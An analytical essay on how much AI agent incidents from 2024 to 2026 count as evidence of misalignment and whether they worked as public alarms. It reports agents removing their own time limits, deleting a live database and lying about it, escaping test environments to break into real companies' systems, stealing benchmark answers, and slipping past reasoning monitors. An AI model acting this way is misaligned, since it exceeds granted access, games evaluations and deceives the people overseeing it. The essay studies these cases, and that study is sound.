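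An incident can be evidence without being an alarm, but the two are related, because people no longer look silly for acting on evidence that is both very strong and public. Anyone who says that an incident was overwhelming evidence, and that everybody saw it but did nothing, has to explain why people ignored it. They may have been too embarrassed to react, but the evidence may also have been weaker than claimed. If an incident should only raise a sensible person's estimate from 10% to 14%, most people will carry on as before, even if they wouldn't be embarrassed to react.

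### What an incident is evidence of

Yudkowsky's alarm was about AGI being near, and most agent incidents have little bearing on that. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a critique from the UK AI Security Institute, separates an AI system's capability (what it can do) from its propensity (what it tends to do). An incident is evidence about AGI only if it reveals a new capability. Breaking into a well-defended network shows skill, whatever led the agent to do it, but wiping a customer's files does not, because any badly written script can do the same.

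Most incidents are better evidence for one of two other claims: that AI systems pursue goals their makers didn't intend, or that people deploy them carelessly. These claims compete to explain the same events. Suppose that an agent deletes a company's files whenever it has unintended goals or the company has been careless, and never otherwise. Beforehand, the chance of unintended goals was 10% and the chance of carelessness was 30%, independently of each other. The chance of a deletion was then 1 − 0.9 × 0.7, or 37%, so once the files are gone, the chance of unintended goals rises to

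0.10 / 0.37 ≈ 27%

An investigator then discovers that the company gave the agent an administrator's password it didn't need. In this example, the company's carelessness was enough to cause the deletion, so the chance of unintended goals drops back to 10%. The first headline about an incident can therefore be stronger evidence of unintended goals than the full report.

Some details are harder to blame on the company. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. It scores each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and finds both in 25 cases. Giving an agent a password it didn't need can explain how it was able to delete files, but not why it then covered up the deletion. An honest mistake still has to be ruled out, since AI systems also give false accounts of their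 work by mistake.

Summerfield and colleagues suggest a way to check whether a frightening story has too much influence on how researchers interpret a result. In some experiments, researchers tell a model to finish a set of problems at all costs and also to shut itself down. When the model sometimes keeps going, they report that it resists shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues propose giving a model equally contradictory instructions about which of two desserts to recommend. If its answers vary just as much, the shutdown result is mostly evidence that models handle contradictory instructions inconsistently.

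The strength of the evidence also depends on which explanations are compared. In an online appendix to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares listed six kinds of misbehaviour, including blackmail in a test and cheating on coding tasks. They argued that these fit the theory that AIs have alien drives much better than the theory that AIs are easy to make nice. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, replied that all six are distinctly human. Suppose that blackmail has a 30% chance of turning up in testing if AIs have alien drives, a 30% chance if they have human ones, and a 5% chance if they are easy to make nice. Blackmail would then be strong evidence against the theory that AIs are easy to make nice, with a likelihood ratio of 6, but no evidence about whether their drives are alien or human. Both sides could therefore be right about the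 comparison they chose, and the blackmail would be a problem for the developer whether the drives are alien or human.

### One incident and ten

Take the hypothesis that current training methods leave agents with unintended goals that they pursue in ordinary use, and suppose that someone thinks it 10% likely. She expects a certain kind of incident in a given month with a probability of 60% if the hypothesis is true and 40% if it is false. If the incident happens, her belief should rise to

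(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.06 / 0.42 ≈ 14%

If the month passes without one, it should fall to

(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.04 / 0.58 ≈ 7%

If she accepts the first calculation, she must also accept the second. At the start of the month she gives an incident a 42% probability, and the average of the two possible results, weighted by their probabilities, is the 10% she started with. If an incident would raise her belief and a quiet month would leave it unchanged, she should already have believed more than 10%. Yudkowsky himself wrote about this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, which adds that somebody who expects to see weak evidence for a theory must also allow a small chance of seeing strong evidence against it.

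Ten incidents can be far more persuasive than one. Each has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so if they are independent, the combined ratio is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and her belief rises from 10% to 87%. But the incidents may share a cause, as when ten copies of one model break out of the same badly configured test, or ten companies install the same faulty tool. If one cause guaranteed all ten, the other nine add no evidence once she knows about the first.

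| Separate causes behind the ten incidents | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 5 | 46% |
| 10 | 87% |

Incidents with a common cause are rarely perfect duplicates, so ten of them usually provide slightly more evidence than one. But the number of incidents matters much less than how many different models, developers and kinds of task they involve.

### Which incidents people hear about

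Months without an incident don't make the news, so they are easy to overlook. Suppose ten independent months include four with an incident and six without, which is exactly what she should expect if the hypothesis is false. Her belief in the hypothesis should fall to 5%, but it will rise to 36% if she counts only the months with incidents.

The growing use of agents makes this worse. Suppose agents cause three incidents per million tasks if the hypothesis is true and two if it is false. If they carry out a million tasks a month, the chance of at least one incident that month is 95% if the hypothesis is true and 86% if it is false, so the news that an incident has occurred has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. At ten million tasks a month, an incident is almost certain either way, so the news is almost no evidence. The rate of incidents per task would be more useful, but calculating it requires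 a count of the tasks that went well.

The largest public tally, kept by the Loss of Control Observatory, has no such count. The observatory, a British project funded by the AI Security Institute, looks for cases in which AI systems lied, ignored instructions, escaped their users' control or otherwise did harm. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents for July 2026, nearly double the figure for June. According to Eastern Eye (2026), the observatory has recorded more than 1,600 incidents this year and relies on posts on X, most of them from software developers who use AI in their work.

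The observatory warns that its figures probably understate the problem. This is plausible, since somebody has to notice an incident, realise that it matters and post about it. But a rise in reports may not mean that agents are behaving worse. If agents did 50% more work in July than in June, and users became a third more likely to post about a bad experience, reports would double even if the agents behaved no worse. Attention does shift. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted news reports into 14 themes and found that some themes gained share of coverage, some lost it, and others came and went.

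Summerfield and colleagues compare the study of scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its makers don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes to talk. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. The researchers studying her had written down her most impressive signs without asking how often such combinations would occur by chance. The excitement faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

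OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit and had lied to him by claiming to be blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and had done the browsing for the model.

Incidents in ordinary use avoid one of these weaknesses, because nobody designed the situation to provoke bad behaviour. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) gives this as a reason to collect them, since behaviour seen in laboratory tests may not occur in real use. But a collection of posts contains only the times when something went wrong, so it can't show how often that happens, as a laboratory can by running a test a thousand times and publishing all the results. Companies that run agents could fill this gap by publishing how many tasks their agents completed and how many their own monitoring flagged.

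### The charge that nothing counts against the argument

*Conservation of Expected Evidence*, by Yudkowsky, describes Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of accused witches. Spee noticed that accusers took anything a woman said or did as proof of her guilt. Critics say arguments about AI catastrophe work the same way.

Barnett and colleagues, who founded the start-up Mechanize, are among the most direct critics. They ask Yudkowsky and Soares for testable predictions about the systems that come before superintelligence, not for an unfriendly superintelligence itself, and they complain that the pair's theory "only ever explains data after the fact". In their view, Yudkowsky predicted neither today's language models nor how easy it would be to make them behave in a friendly way, and then said that his theory had been compatible with both.

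The investor Marc Andreessen makes a broader version of the charge. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks his case into premises. One is that claims with no testable hypothesis are religious speculation, not science. Another is that the feared AI is a contradiction, because it would be clever enough to destroy the world but so limited that a bug or a blindly followed rule could send it off course.

These critics are attacking the theory that AI will be catastrophic, not the essay about alarms, but the essay can make the problem worse. If incidents support the theory, and the public's indifference to them supports it too, a believer may seem never to see evidence against the theory.

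One reply is that extinction is hard to study by experiment, because, as Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) point out in *Extinction Risks from AI*, nobody should test the hypothesis directly unless they are already confident that it is false. Theory may not be able to replace experiment either. They give the example of a model in which the Moon stands still, which can't help settle whether a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A model of AI risk similarly has to let the AI take apart almost anything around it and find ways past its restrictions, and it has to include an outcome that represents human extinction. Such a model may be too complicated to solve. They conclude that the danger might be invisible to current science whether or not it is real.

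This is a good answer to anyone who treats the lack of proof as proof of safety. It doesn't give anyone a reason to worry more, since the evidence would look the same in either case. It also doesn't excuse people from testing the parts of the argument that can be tested, and Kovarik and colleagues suggest dividing the question into smaller ones.

Barnett and colleagues think Yudkowsky ignores the evidence that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers train a chatbot over and over until it acts friendly, so its friendliness reveals little about its goals. Barnett and colleagues object that one could just as well suspect that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone.

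The cookie example is less of a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares than it looks. People have long experience of colleagues, almost none of whom are poisoners, but nobody has comparable experience of highly capable AI. Suppose that a chatbot behaves well in 99% of conversations if its goals are good and in 95% if they are not. A good conversation then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.04 in favour of good goals, while a bad one has a ratio of 5 against them. So it is reasonable to learn more from one bad conversation than from one good one.

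But small ratios also add up. On these figures, about 39 pleasant conversations would cancel out one bad one if they were independent, and people have billions of them. The best defence for Yudkowsky and Soares is that the conversations aren't independent, because the same training produced the good behaviour in all of them. That is correct, but the same discount reduced ten incidents to one, and anyone who applies it to the pleasant conversations has to apply it to the incidents too.

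A third reply is that a prediction can only decide between two theories where they disagree. Sceptics such as Barnett and colleagues also expect AI to go on flattering its users and exploiting loopholes in how its work is scored, so more incidents of that kind won't settle the argument, and the sceptics' theory is as hard to refute as the pessimists'. This is a fair point, but someone who is almost certain of disaster ought to be able to name some event before the disaster that a sceptic would bet against.

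The two sides disagree about one thing that can already be measured. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to keep making AI safer by releasing it, watching for problems and fixing them, and they say this has made language models dramatically more controllable since GPT-1. Yudkowsky and Soares think that methods that work on weak systems must also work the first time on a system strong enough to win, with no chance to correct mistakes. They could accept that safety will improve steadily until then. But if they also expect misbehaviour to get worse as AI becomes more capable, that forecast could turn out wrong.

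### Two predictions

The charge is easier to assess if we separate what people predict about AI systems from what they predict about other people.

| | About AI systems | About people |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | As agents become more capable, they will keep pursuing unintended goals, even when people deploy them carefully | No event before AGI will make it common knowledge that action is due and acceptable |
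| What would refute it | Over several generations of more capable agents, the rate of such behaviour per task falls close to zero, including in tests where the agents have no sign that anyone is watching | After some event short of AGI, the leading developers and governments soon take a costly step together, each expecting the others to approve |
| What has no bearing on it | Whether the public cares | How many incidents there are |

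Yudkowsky's 2017 essay makes only the second prediction. One successful alarm before AGI would refute it, but nobody can confirm it until AGI arrives.

The charge would be fair if believers explained away the failure of each prediction. If incidents become rarer, contrary to the first prediction, a believer can say that the agents have learned to hide their goals. They might have, and a fall in detected incidents is weaker evidence of safety if agents can tell when somebody is watching. But it must still be *some* evidence of safety, since at least a few agents with bad goals would fail to hide them, as the deceptive agents in METR's catalogue did. Someone who treats a fall in incidents as a sign of better hiding, and a rise as a sign of worse goals, is counting both as evidence of danger, just as Spee's witch-hunters counted both good and bad conduct as evidence of guilt.

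Yudkowsky's prediction leaves room for a badly reasoned panic, so if governments stopped AI development after a disaster, a defender of his essay could call it a panic and say that the prediction still held. To prevent this, the defender would have to say in advance which actions, by whom and how soon, would count as a response to an alarm.

Public indifference is also weaker support for the second prediction than it appears. People might ignore an incident because they are hiding their worry from each other, as Yudkowsky's theory implies, or because they don't think it matters. A survey could distinguish these by asking people privately how worried they are and how worried they think everyone else is. An alarm could make a big difference if most people are worried but believe the others aren't, which is called pluralistic ignorance. If most people aren't worried, there would be no hidden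 worry for an alarm to reveal.

Public indifference to an incident can still raise a person's estimate of the overall danger, because a fault that people ignore won't get fixed. Someone who reasons this way must lower her estimate when people do respond. If she would be just as worried after a strong public reaction as after indifference, she isn't using the reaction as evidence.

### When experts' calm is evidence

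An expert's calm is evidence against danger if she would have been less likely to stay calm had the danger been real. Suppose an expert who has studied an AI system stays calm 80% of the time if it is safe and 40% of the time if it is dangerous. Her calm halves the odds of danger. Five such experts who reach their views separately would reduce even odds to 1 to 32, or a 3% chance of danger. If one studied the system and the other four copied her, the odds should fall only to 1 to 2, or 33%. If all five would have seemed calm whatever they found, the chance should stay at 50%.

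People who copy each other's calm can also end up calmer than anyone's evidence justifies. In Grace's restatement of Yudkowsky's theory, each person reacts less than they privately think they should, and the others take this as a sign of safety, lower their estimate of the danger, and react less than even the new estimate warrants.

Suppose everyone has evidence pointing to a 40% risk, but mild embarrassment leads each person to show only three quarters of the concern they feel. If they give equal weight to their own evidence and to the concern that others show, they will settle on believing 32% and showing 24%. If they give 80% of the weight to each other, they will end up believing 20% and showing 15%. The same embarrassment therefore does much more harm in a profession where people defer heavily to each other, though, as Grace would expect, it doesn't eliminate their concern.

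Not all AI experts are calm. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites both Yann LeCun's estimate that the chance of doom is below 1% and a paper on managing extreme AI risks by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and many others. But worried experts can copy each other too. Summerfield and colleagues note that a small, overlapping set of authors wrote most of the papers claiming to find scheming. Those authors belong to a close-knit community that already expected AGI soon, which creates a risk of groupthink. Ten alarming papers from one such community may provide little more evidence than one, just as ten incidents with the same cause do.

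The simplest way to find out whether experts are copying one another is to ask each for a private estimate, show them the others' answers, and ask again. If their first answers vary widely and their second ones are close together, their public agreement comes mostly from copying. If their private estimates are also higher than their public ones, they are hiding some of their concern.

How experts reached their view also matters. Five experts provide five sources of evidence if each has tested different systems, but only one if they all cite the same senior colleague. An expert whose view depends on evidence should be able to name a result that would worry her. If that result appears and she stays just as calm without finding a fault in it, her calm was never evidence that the system was safe.

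## Agent incidents from 2024 to 2026, judged as evidence and as alarms

In 2024 an AI system removed a time limit from its own code. In 2026 models from several developers broke into the computers of unrelated companies while being tested. We can judge each incident as evidence by asking what happened and which explanations it favours. To judge it as an alarm, we have to ask who came to know that other people knew, and what that knowledge let them do without embarrassment. Changes that seem to result from an incident may have begun before it, so we also have to check when they started.

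### A time limit and a badly built test

Scott Alexander's essay *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, examines two episodes from 2024. In the first, the Japanese start-up Sakana built an "AI scientist" that ran small computing experiments and wrote papers about them. Its developers gave it a time limit, and when it ran over, it edited its own code to remove the limit. Jimmy Koppel looked into the episode and was unimpressed. The system's coding tool showed a language model an error message and asked for a fix. The error was that time had run out, so the model removed the time limit.

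The other episode involved OpenAI's model o1, nicknamed Strawberry. Testers asked o1 to hack into a protected file, but they had built the test badly and the file was out of reach. The model got what it needed through a part of the testers' own system that they had left open by mistake. OpenAI called this benign but said it showed elements of power seeking, since o1 had gathered extra resources when its goal proved impossible.

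The Sakana episode is almost no evidence of unintended goals, because a tool built to clear error messages would have done the same thing. The o1 episode is slightly more useful. It doesn't show whether the model was seeking power or trying anything that might finish the task, since either kind of model would have taken the open route. But it is evidence against the hope that a model will stop and report the problem when a task is impossible. Anyone who dismissed the episode as the result of the testers' mistake was right about the cause, but testers kept making mistakes, and by 2026 models could do much more with them.

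Alexander was more interested in how people reacted. He writes that in 2010 people could easily say what a dangerous AI would do. It would lie to users, do things its creators didn't want, edit its own code to gain power, or hack its way out of a test. By 2024 AI had done some version of all of these, and each seemed dull once people looked at the details. He compares this to the way people treated chess, conversation and the Winograd schemas, which one of Yudkowsky's panellists had expected to remain unsolved for two years. After a GPT model solved the schemas easily, some scientists suggested that it had seen the answers in its training data.

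He offers three reasons for this pattern. Intelligence may be unexpectedly easy to fake, or people may be too proud to credit a machine with it. Or intelligence may always consist of unintelligent parts, so that any ability looks like mere search or pattern matching once somebody understands it. He accepts all three but leans towards the last. He then imagines a future in which "everyone knows" that AIs sometimes try to escape, manipulate users and hide what they are doing, and people leave the problem to the cybersecurity staff.

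In that future, the danger signs are common knowledge, but there is no alarm because nobody takes them as a reason to act. Nobody is secretly worried either, so social permission would change nothing.

Alexander admits that he can't call this reaction wrong, and in Sakana's case it was right. One way to test a mundane explanation is to remove the proposed cause and see whether the behaviour stops. If Koppel is right, a system that nobody has told to fix errors won't change its time limit. The two episodes caused a stir among people who already followed AI risk, so they could assume that others in their circle had heard. Alexander doesn't mention anyone who acted differently as a result.

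### The deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze meant to prevent any changes to live systems. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reported that he had also told the agent not to change code without permission, and that the agent had faked data and lied.

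The agent could do this damage only because Replit let it work directly on live data, a fault in the product's design. Its disobedience is good evidence that written instructions don't reliably restrain an agent, whether or not the agent had goals of its own.

The false statements look more like scheming, but one of them is evidence against it. The agent told Lemkin that it could not undo the deletion, and he seems to have believed it. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that reverses database changes. An agent trying to play down its mistake would have had no reason to call the loss permanent, so it probably didn't know the deletion could be reversed. The agent also admitted to running unauthorised commands, but language models often agree with accusations, so the confession reveals little about why it ran them.

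Lemkin told the story in public posts on X as it happened, and the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page links the incident to five reports. People who build software with agents could reasonably assume that their colleagues had heard about it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, told Lemkin the deletion was unacceptable, and the company began separating development databases from live ones.

The incident clearly caused that change, since Masad was answering Lemkin and the fix addressed what had gone wrong. But it didn't give anybody social permission they had lacked, because customers have never been embarrassed to complain about lost data. Even Lemkin, in the middle of his complaint, called Replit "a tool, with flaws like every tool", which is much the attitude Alexander had predicted.

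### Models that left their tests

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers, disclosed that an autonomous system had broken into its servers. Five days later OpenAI announced that the intruders were two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful one it had not released. Kahn and Forlini (2026) explain in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that the models had escaped from a test of their hacking ability and were trying to steal the answers to it. Conger reports in *Autonomous Threat* that the models had worked out that Hugging Face might hold clues.

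Anthropic then searched its own records. On 30 July it reported three incidents, found among 141,006 test runs, in which its Claude models got into real organisations' systems. It found a fourth in August. Meta and Google later confirmed cases of their own, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

All four Anthropic incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. The partner gave Claude a fictional scenario and asked it to retrieve secret information from another machine. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left Claude connected to the real internet. Claude was also running without the cyber safeguards of released models, which is standard in such tests. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Claude kept referring to its surroundings as a simulation, so the company thought Claude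 had attacked real targets by mistake.

Anthropic changed its mind in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), and now blames two faults in the models as well: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even though this could do harm. The company also regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

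The best evidence for the new reading comes from an experiment in which Anthropic restarted the models from points in the original transcripts, changed the clues about whether the situation was real, and watched what they did next. If a model had attacked only because it thought nothing was real, clearer signs that the situation was real should have stopped it.

| Model | What it assumed at the time | What happened in the reruns | Explanation favoured |
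|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Its surroundings were simulated | Clearer signs of reality made little difference, and only unambiguous proof stopped it | Recklessness |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was a real company but part of the exercise | Hints that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to go ahead | A careless mistake about permission |
| Internal research model | It was using a copy of the whole internet | It usually continued, although it had stopped in the original run once it realised the truth | Some of each |

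Anthropic believes that none of these incidents would have happened if the exercises had been properly cut off from the internet. That is probably true, but the misconfiguration doesn't fully explain the incidents, because models behaved differently under the same setup. When Anthropic recreated the faulty exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

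The misconfiguration can't explain one other case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model then took a series of unauthorised actions online.

The incidents are much stronger evidence that agents pursue their tasks recklessly than that they scheme, and none of them shows that Claude had secret aims. Anthropic found that the models never tried to hide what they had done, never coordinated with other agents and never pursued anything except the assigned exercise. It regards the incidents as more serious versions of faults it already knew about, and thinks they are unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

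Anthropic is judging its own product, so an outside opinion would help. It has signed an agreement with METR, which catalogues agent incidents, for an independent investigation of at least eight weeks. Anthropic's findings about monitoring are less reassuring than its findings about motive. Some of its automated monitors look for sabotage and recklessness by reading a model's reasoning. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

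### How much the OpenAI breach proved

The cause of the Hugging Face breach is less clear. Several security specialists blamed the people running the test. Deirdre Mulligan, a professor at Berkeley, told Conger that OpenAI seemed not to have built an adequate test environment. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, McKerchar called the breach more of a containment story than an attacker story.

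The benchmark may also have rewarded stealing the answers. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* quotes David Spies, who found that a model could fail for exploiting the wrong weakness even though it wasn't told which one was right, so a model that found two weaknesses would have had to guess. Alexander concluded that stealing the answers was the only way to get a good score, and he worried that developers might be training models on exercises with the same flaw. If they are, the breach is evidence about how developers train models as well as how they contain them.

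The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris warned against concluding from the breach that current alignment training doesn't work. He suspected that OpenAI had not given some of the models any such training. Alexander replied that this was only a guess, since OpenAI had confirmed only that the models lacked the filters that block dangerous cyber activity. Shlegeris also worried that people concerned about AI would overclaim and then look foolish when more evidence came out. So fear of embarrassment can lead people to present better evidence, as well as keep them quiet.

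The breach added little evidence about what AI can do. Barry (2026) writes in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that expert assessments and benchmarks had already led the research group Epoch AI to expect that leading models could carry out this kind of attack. Someone who was already 90% sure of that could become at most ten percentage points more confident after seeing it happen. The breach was even weaker evidence that AGI had arrived. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes an expert in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* who said the breach did not prove the OpenAI chief executive's claim that the singularity, a period of runaway AI progress, had begun.

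The damage was limited, and Alexander criticised the economist Tyler Cowen for finding that reassuring, comparing it to learning that you have cancer and relaxing because the first symptom is a mild cough. The comparison is partly fair, because if harm grows with capability, the earliest incidents should usually be mild even if the technology is dangerous. But we would also expect mild incidents if the danger were small, so they are weak evidence for either side.

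### Stories and rates

METR's catalogue of agent incidents only grows, so it can't show whether agents are improving. Measuring improvement requires putting agents in the same situation repeatedly and counting how often they misbehave, as Anthropic did with its recreated exercise. The original incident showed only that Mythos 5 was capable of serious harm. The rates show that it usually caused such harm in that situation, and that the two newer models did so less than half as often. This improvement is hard to interpret because the newer models caused harm only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true of the recreated exercise.

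Rates also help test explanations. Anthropic trained all three models, so the choice of developer alone can't explain the difference between them. In a separate measurement, the company found that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning, which may explain some of the improvement.

A rate can still mislead if people forget what it measures. The three incidents that Anthropic reported in July involved six of its 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. In the recreated exercise, Mythos 5 did serious harm four times out of five. Both figures can be right, because presumably few of the original runs put the model in a similar situation. The first figure is the better guide to how often such harm happened in Anthropic's testing, while the second is the better guide to what might happen if agents met such situations more often.

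Counts also depend on how incidents are detected. NIST, the US standards agency, found agents cheating on a variety of evaluations, but cautioned that its figures reflect what its transcript-review tool detected, not how a model behaves in absolute terms.

Rates are valuable as evidence but make poor alarms. A rate has no victim and no date on which everyone hears of it, and someone who reads a table of rates doesn't know whether their colleagues have read it. Readers can also respond by switching to a different model, which requires no one else's agreement. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes a "trend line trap", in which AI policy specialists hope that graphs will move decision makers who know little about computers. A rate could work as an alarm if companies or regulators agreed beforehand on a level that would trigger action, as some developers have done with capability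 thresholds.

### What became easier to say

Digital Spirits describes people's surprise in July as unexpected. Much of what alarmed them had already happened. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used Claude to automate 80–90% of the work in several successful operations. Between December and February, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed, deep inside a 244-page document, that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had broken out of its test environment and posted on public web pages.

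The author suspects that the July breach drew attention partly because the companies themselves stressed that it mattered. If so, the earlier incidents were evidence that anyone could have found, and the July breach differed because people with authority announced it publicly. This is close to Yudkowsky's distinction between smoke and alarms. However, the July breach was also stronger evidence in one respect, because OpenAI's model had found and exploited a previously unknown flaw. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of the announcement.

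The clearest change was that it became acceptable for a company to admit that its own models had done something similar. Anthropic went looking because of OpenAI's disclosure and published its results nine days after that disclosure. Meta followed on 6 August and Google in September. A company risks less embarrassment if another has already confessed, so we would expect this pattern if the first disclosure made later ones more acceptable, although the later companies may also have feared that the news would leak.

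Some observers even took the admission of incidents as boasting. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes an analyst, Chirag Mehta, who joked that Anthropic was claiming to be much better than OpenAI because it had three incidents. OpenAI is harder to suspect of boasting, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that it had paused training after the breach. As Alexander noted, a company is unlikely to invent an incident that makes it pause training.

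By the end of July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI developers had signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

Shakeel Hashim, editor of the publication Transformer, thought the letter's main purpose was to create common knowledge that the American developers might all be willing to stop if their rivals did. Alexander made a similar point about individual employees, who now all knew that their executives approved of supporting a slowdown. As with Ann's remark about the smoke, people who read the letter learned a lot about each other but little about the danger.

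It is less clear that the breach caused the letter. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*, the commentator Andrew Curran wrote that people he knew at AI companies had begun to change their attitudes in June because of what they saw in internal tests. This is only his impression of people he knows, but a letter with so many senior signatories takes time to arrange, so the breach may have sped up an effort already under way.

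### Whether anyone heard an alarm

The blogger thezvi subtitled the newsletter *AI #179 Part 2* "Hearing The Fire Alarm". Others used the weaker term "warning shot". Peter Wallich, a former employee of the UK AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that he considered the breach a clear warning shot, and Common Dreams quoted the researcher Theo Bearman calling it a "quintessential warning shot". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, said it should be a wake-up call about loss of control.

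On the other side, Jake Williams of IANS Research strongly suspected a failure of controls in OpenAI's laboratory. He concluded that businesses should stop trusting OpenAI with sensitive data, which is a reason to change supplier and not to slow down AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, took a position between the two. He doubted that the breach alone would lead to regulation, but thought it added to several earlier shocks, and that there were now enough cases to make the trend clear.

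People who were alarmed didn't necessarily think that others were. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, said its writer had become much more worried but reported that society was "mostly not waking up". Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* likewise argued that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied. If worried people looked around and saw calm, the attack had not created the common knowledge that an alarm is supposed to create. But the calm may have been a case of pluralistic ignorance, in which many people were privately worried and each assumed that the others weren't.

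Thezvi's newsletter also quotes Harlan Stewart's challenge to everyone who had said they would support a pause in AI development only after a warning shot. Stewart wrote that an AI agent had now escaped and broken into another company, and asked what they were still waiting for. He was trying to hold people to an earlier commitment, which is one of the ways Grace thought a fire alarm might work. The challenge was weak because few of them had probably specified beforehand which event would count.

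### What governments did

American policy changed several times in 2026, and the first change came before the breach.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Connection with the Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| June | President Trump ordered a voluntary process for testing models before release | None, since it came first |
| Late July | Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act | A sponsor named the breach as a reason |
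| 3 August | Leaders of a House subcommittee summoned Altman to a briefing, and 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records | Both letters were about the breach |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | One clause concerns models that hack in unintended ways |
| 3 December | The White House announced deadlines for the accord | Indirect |

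Kahn and Forlini trace the White House's change of approach to April, when the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model worried national security officials and financial regulators. The later breach led to letters and a bill within two weeks, but it didn't dominate discussion in Washington. When Altman visited Congress at the end of July, reporters asked whether Hugging Face had come up, and he answered "not really".

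The accord commits Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord's clause on hacking followed a run of disclosures by the companies. The incidents therefore probably prompted that clause, but they explain the accord as a whole less well, because it also covers biological and chemical threats and continues the voluntary approach of June.

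The companies made these promises together and in public, which is how people solve a coordination problem, but they gave up little by making them. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the White House responded to rising concern about AI with what Trump called "self-policing". The accord is voluntary and one page long. It doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test the safeguards, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

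The later deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its commitments. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

### The employees who would not give their names

On 24 November 2026 Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some of the sources thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. They worried that training by reward teaches models to cheat, and that the most advanced models increasingly conceal their reasoning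 or give explanations designed to satisfy the people checking them.

Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* notes that the Axios report also linked unreleased models to the Hugging Face breach. But the employees mainly complained about what they had seen in their own companies' tests, which was better evidence than the public incidents. Those incidents may have made it easier for them to talk to a reporter.

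Politicians felt free to respond. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii said that alarm was nearly universal and that putting off action until the following year was indefensible. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic told it that it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company.

Two dozen people are a small part of two large companies, so the report can't establish how common these fears are. It also didn't measure what employees think their colleagues believe, so it can't show how much worry they are hiding from each other, though how they spoke offers a clue. In July, senior staff signed a letter asking the government to help pace AI development. In November, Axios did not name the employees who feared that their bosses would put profit before safety. By late 2026, people at these companies could evidently call for a coordinated slowdown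 in public, but some still wanted anonymity before criticising their own employer.
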